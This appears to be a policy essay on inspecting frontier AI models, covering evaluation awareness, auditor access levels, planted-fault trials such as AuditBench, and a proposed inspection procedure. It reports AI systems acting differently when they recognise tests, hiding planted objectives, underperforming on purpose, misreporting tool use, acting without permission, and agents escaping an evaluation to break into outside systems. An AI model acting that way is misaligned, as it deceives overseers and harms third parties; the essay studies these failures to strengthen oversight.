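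Tests can greatly understate how often a model misbehaves if the model can recognise them. Suppose a model misbehaves 1 per cent of the time when it takes a situation as real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests, it will take only about 30 of 3,000 runs as real, and there is a 74 per cent chance that it misbehaves in none of them. In that case, the evaluators would report an upper bound of 0.1 per cent, when the true rate is 1 per cent.

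That is close to a worst case, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, or act differently if it does. But there is direct evidence that awareness of being tested can change behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation made it act covertly more often, and adding reasoning about being tested made it do so less often.

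Tests can also overstate a model's faults, since a model may do things in an obvious simulation that it would not do to a real target. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in simulated cybersecurity tasks. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unauthorised attack on the simulated software supply chain in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI acknowledged that awareness of the simulation could have influenced some of this behaviour, but still counted the attacks as failures because the model had not followed the test's instructions. That seems right, particularly for runs in which AISI had told Astra that anything not listed was off limits.

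Developers often check for evaluation awareness by counting how often a model says it is being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this count in safety tests of a model called Beam with the count in real use. The two were similar, except in tests where a user tries to get around the model's safeguards. This comparison is useful for finding badly designed tests, but a low count is weak evidence that a model is unaware of being tested, given Anthropic's findings on unspoken awareness.

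Evaluators can make tests more realistic, but only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates clues in the test environment that a model is being tested, which better design can remove, from clues in the task itself. Many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes situations where developers probably do not yet use models. Being placed in such a situation is therefore good evidence of a test, however realistic the details.

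The tester's identity can also affect the results. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported that models behave somewhat differently depending on who seems to be asking, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work at an AI company. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models' reasoning no longer shows this.

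### Tests made from real conversations

Williams and colleagues tried to avoid recognisable tests by making new ones from past ChatGPT conversations whose users allow OpenAI to use their data. They removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model wrote the next reply, and a grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the model's release, the researchers compared the rates of misbehaviour predicted from these tests with the rates in real use. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

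GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness in these simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real use on all three measures the researchers tried. When the frequency of disallowed content changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

The method was less good at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulation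 and the real product, which OpenAI may be able to fix.

Simulations are still likely to miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of including one. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked.

Outside evaluators also lack recent conversations, which only the developer has. Williams and colleagues repeated the work with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average prediction was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data. With WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Inspectors would be left with this less accurate method if an inspection law covered only the model and not a sample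 of how people use it.

Experts disagree about how much inspectors should rely on samples of real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that inspectors need to sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objected that such samples do not reveal new problems before they happen. Samples of real use are the best way to measure a common failure, but to find a rare and dangerous one, evaluators have to create the conditions for it and accept that the model may detect the test.

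### What each level of access adds

An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs has to guess which inputs will trigger a fault. With access to the model's internals, evaluators can look for signs that do not appear in its answers. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internals, for example, indicated that the model was aware it was transgressing when it took reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Evaluators can also look in the training data for what taught the model to misbehave, and use the company's records and staff to check whether it tested the same system it sells.

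Brundage and colleagues combine these kinds of access into four "AI Assurance Levels":

| Level | Access and duration | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of the model through a programming interface, some internal information; weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the company's documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practices that differ from the documents | $300,000–600,000 |
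| 2, moderate | Some of the model's internals and training data, test logs, staff interviews; months | Careless practices; favourable results that the company picked out | Problems in areas they did not sample; hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | All models, training data and relevant staff; several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
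| 4, very high | Everything, with tamper-evident records and short-notice visits; continuous | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. When they published the framework in January 2026, they thought the third level might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. METR's arrangement at Anthropic, which gives it access to staff and internal systems, is closer to the second level than to the first.

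These levels are a proposal, and nobody has measured how many more faults auditors find at each one. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain work if governments required audits. Still, an auditor who can use only the programming interface probably could not discover that the company sells a different version from the one it submitted.

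A major benefit of the higher levels is that auditors can examine more than one of a developer's models. A developer usually has many, including unfinished versions, models adapted for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so an audit can be right about the best-known model and still miss the most dangerous one. Access to documents alone does not solve this. Chiodo says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

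### Planting faults to test the auditors

Researchers can measure detection probability for people who audit AI models as engineers do for crack inspectors, by planting faults and counting how many the auditors find. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) was an early attempt. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams found the objective researchers had hidden in a model. The result was encouraging, but with only four teams and one fault, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a team's chance of success runs from 19 to 99 per cent.

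Even a better score on a small trial leaves much uncertainty. If auditors find 9 of 10 planted faults, the interval runs from roughly 56 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. (The 61 per cent figure for nine out of ten cracks was a one-sided limit, which allows only for the chance that good luck raised the score.) If they find 90 of 100, the interval narrows to between 82 and 95 per cent.

AuditBench is much larger, with 56 faulty models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and scepticism about AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in four versions of the same model. Two versions learned it from example conversations and two from invented documents describing it. The researchers then used one of two methods to train each version not to admit the behaviour when asked.

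The auditor was an AI agent, a model that can use software tools and take many steps by itself. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied passages for the faulty model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent.

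Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. Across tools, the agent found an average of 51.3 per cent of the behaviours in the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent in the hardest. In the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points. A developer could therefore report a high detection probability by planting faults in a way that makes them easy to find.

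The evidence for giving auditors access to a model's internals was mixed. Tools that read them helped a little with the easiest models but slightly reduced success with models given the stronger training against confessing. One tool, meant to make models more honest, cut overall success to 22.3 per cent, partly because models admitted to faults they did not have and the agent followed these false leads. But Sheshadri and colleagues cite an experiment in which access to outputs alone was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Tools for reading internals are still new, and a more capable auditor might use them better.

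Auditors can also fail to use a good tool. One tool let the agent have the model continue a piece of text, but when the agent had to write that text itself, it never used the tool in two-thirds of its attempts. Many of the bridge inspectors similarly gave critical welds only a cursory look. A trial should therefore test the whole audit, including the people or agents who carry it out, rather than each instrument separately.

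AuditBench does not measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted fault and the auditing agent could make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. A real inspector does not know whether there is a fault to find, and a regulator cannot hold back a product because of ten guesses. A trial of AI auditors should therefore include many models without planted faults, just as trials of crack inspectors include sound metal.

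It is not clear how closely planted faults resemble natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that the faults they planted may be easier to find, because training a model on one narrow behaviour leaves distinctive traces in its internals. A natural fault may be spread more widely through the model. But many natural faults may be easier to find because nobody has trained the model to hide them.

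Old models with faults that developers discovered only after release would make a more realistic test. One such fault, calculator hacking, appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues' automated audit detected it when they later applied their method to that model. But this was a single attempt with a fairly common fault, so it shows only that the method can work. Developers could help by keeping a shared collection of such models and giving them to auditors who do not know what the faults are.

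### Testing before internal use

A developer's staff may use a model for months before customers do, so inspection before release comes too late to prevent harm that occurs inside the company or starts there and spreads. Testing itself also caused damage in 2026.

The Hugging Face attack in July began as a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI's agents escaped the evaluation while trying to complete their assignment, compromised external accounts and got into Hugging Face's systems. Eastern Eye reported that more than 1,000 agents were involved. OpenAI has also disclosed that its systems interacted inappropriately with American and Australian government websites. One experimental model accessed an Australian health database, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai,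 2026).

On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was training got past the restrictions meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring software alerted the company after 15 minutes, but stopping the training run took about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The monitoring worked reasonably well, but a fast agent can do a great deal in two hours. A system that automatically suspended the run and then called an engineer would have been safer, though false alarms would sometimes interrupt training.

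OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. By mid-November it had resumed training with the models cut off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Anthropic has also reported incidents in which test versions of its models accessed outside platforms.

Cutting off the internet makes tests safer but less realistic, because many agents need live services to do their work. Williams and colleagues partly solve this by having another AI model imitate those services' responses. They tried it on records of OpenAI employees' programming work, using a third model to pick the real record from each pair. When the simulator had no extra help, the third model picked the simulation only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing,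 after they gave the simulator the original conversation, the right version of the code and examples of past responses, among other things. But the judge was another OpenAI model, and a different one might detect differences that it missed.

A regulator should therefore require a check of the test environment before anyone gives a new model access to tools, and an assessment of the model before employees use it widely. The assessment before public release would then be the third hold point, not the first.

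### How a test stopped GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and reported inaccurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and reporting its work to users.

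GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved in that it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and restraint. A test that counted only completed tasks would have shown an improvement, so the tests that stopped the model must have examined how it completed them.

This is good evidence that a test before release can stop a company under strong competitive pressure from releasing a valuable product. It is weaker evidence about hidden faults, because ordinary internal testing found these faults. OpenAI also wrote the tests, set the threshold and made the decision. A less careful developer could have released the model after seeing the same results. AISI's findings about the earlier GPT-6 Astra did not keep that model off the market. However, AISI had tested it without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so the results do not show how the released product behaves.

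OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. A regulator with power over the release would have wanted to run the same tests on both models, along with some new ones. The old tests would show whether the faults were gone, and the new ones would show whether OpenAI had corrected the behaviour in general or only in the situations it had already tested.

### An inspection procedure

An inspection of a frontier model could follow these steps:

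1. Fix the version. The developer stores an exact copy of the model with its instructions, tools and filters. It also gives the inspector a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone alters them. The inspector can then check that the company uses and sells what it submitted. The rules should say which changes require a new inspection, such as further training, a new tool, a weaker filter or a new kind of use.

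2. Set the access. The inspector needs enough access for the claim under examination. Outputs may be enough to show that a model can do something dangerous, but a claim that it has no hidden tendency to deceive also requires internals, training data and interviews with staff. Before the tests start, someone other than the test's designers should check that the model can't reach outside systems and that staff can stop it within minutes.

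3. Test with planted faults. The regulator mixes copies with planted faults, and sound copies, among the models that the inspector examines, without revealing which is which. To show a detection probability of 90 per cent, an inspector would have to find 29 faults out of 29, as with cracks. AuditBench's best tool, at 58 per cent, would have practically no chance of passing. For now, regulators should publish each inspector's measured rates of detection and false alarms instead of demanding 90 per cent. The inspector then reports the results for the real model with the number of runs, the upper bound and any sign that the model recognised the tests.

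4. Back-check. A second organisation repeats a random fifth of the tests on the stored copy, the same share as in Gujarat, and adds some of its own. It should use graders from a different developer. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that graders from the same family as the model may share its assumptions, so their agreement proves less than it seems to.

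5. Hold. The developer may not start wide internal use, or release the model, until the inspector has accepted the results for that stage. The regulator should set the threshold before the tests begin. It should also keep some tests secret and replace them after each failure. If a bad model has a 10 per cent chance of passing, a developer that can try five times has a 41 per cent chance of getting it through.

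6. Monitor after release. The developer can start with a small share of its users and compare the failure rate with the inspector's prediction. At ten million uses a day, 1 per cent of use gives three million conversations in 30 days. If none of them fails, the developer has the same bound of one in a million as from three million laboratory runs, but from real use, provided that the monitoring would have noticed a failure. This works only for faults that society can afford to see once. If a single failure could kill many people, the developer has to rely on the earlier steps and on limits to what the model can reach.
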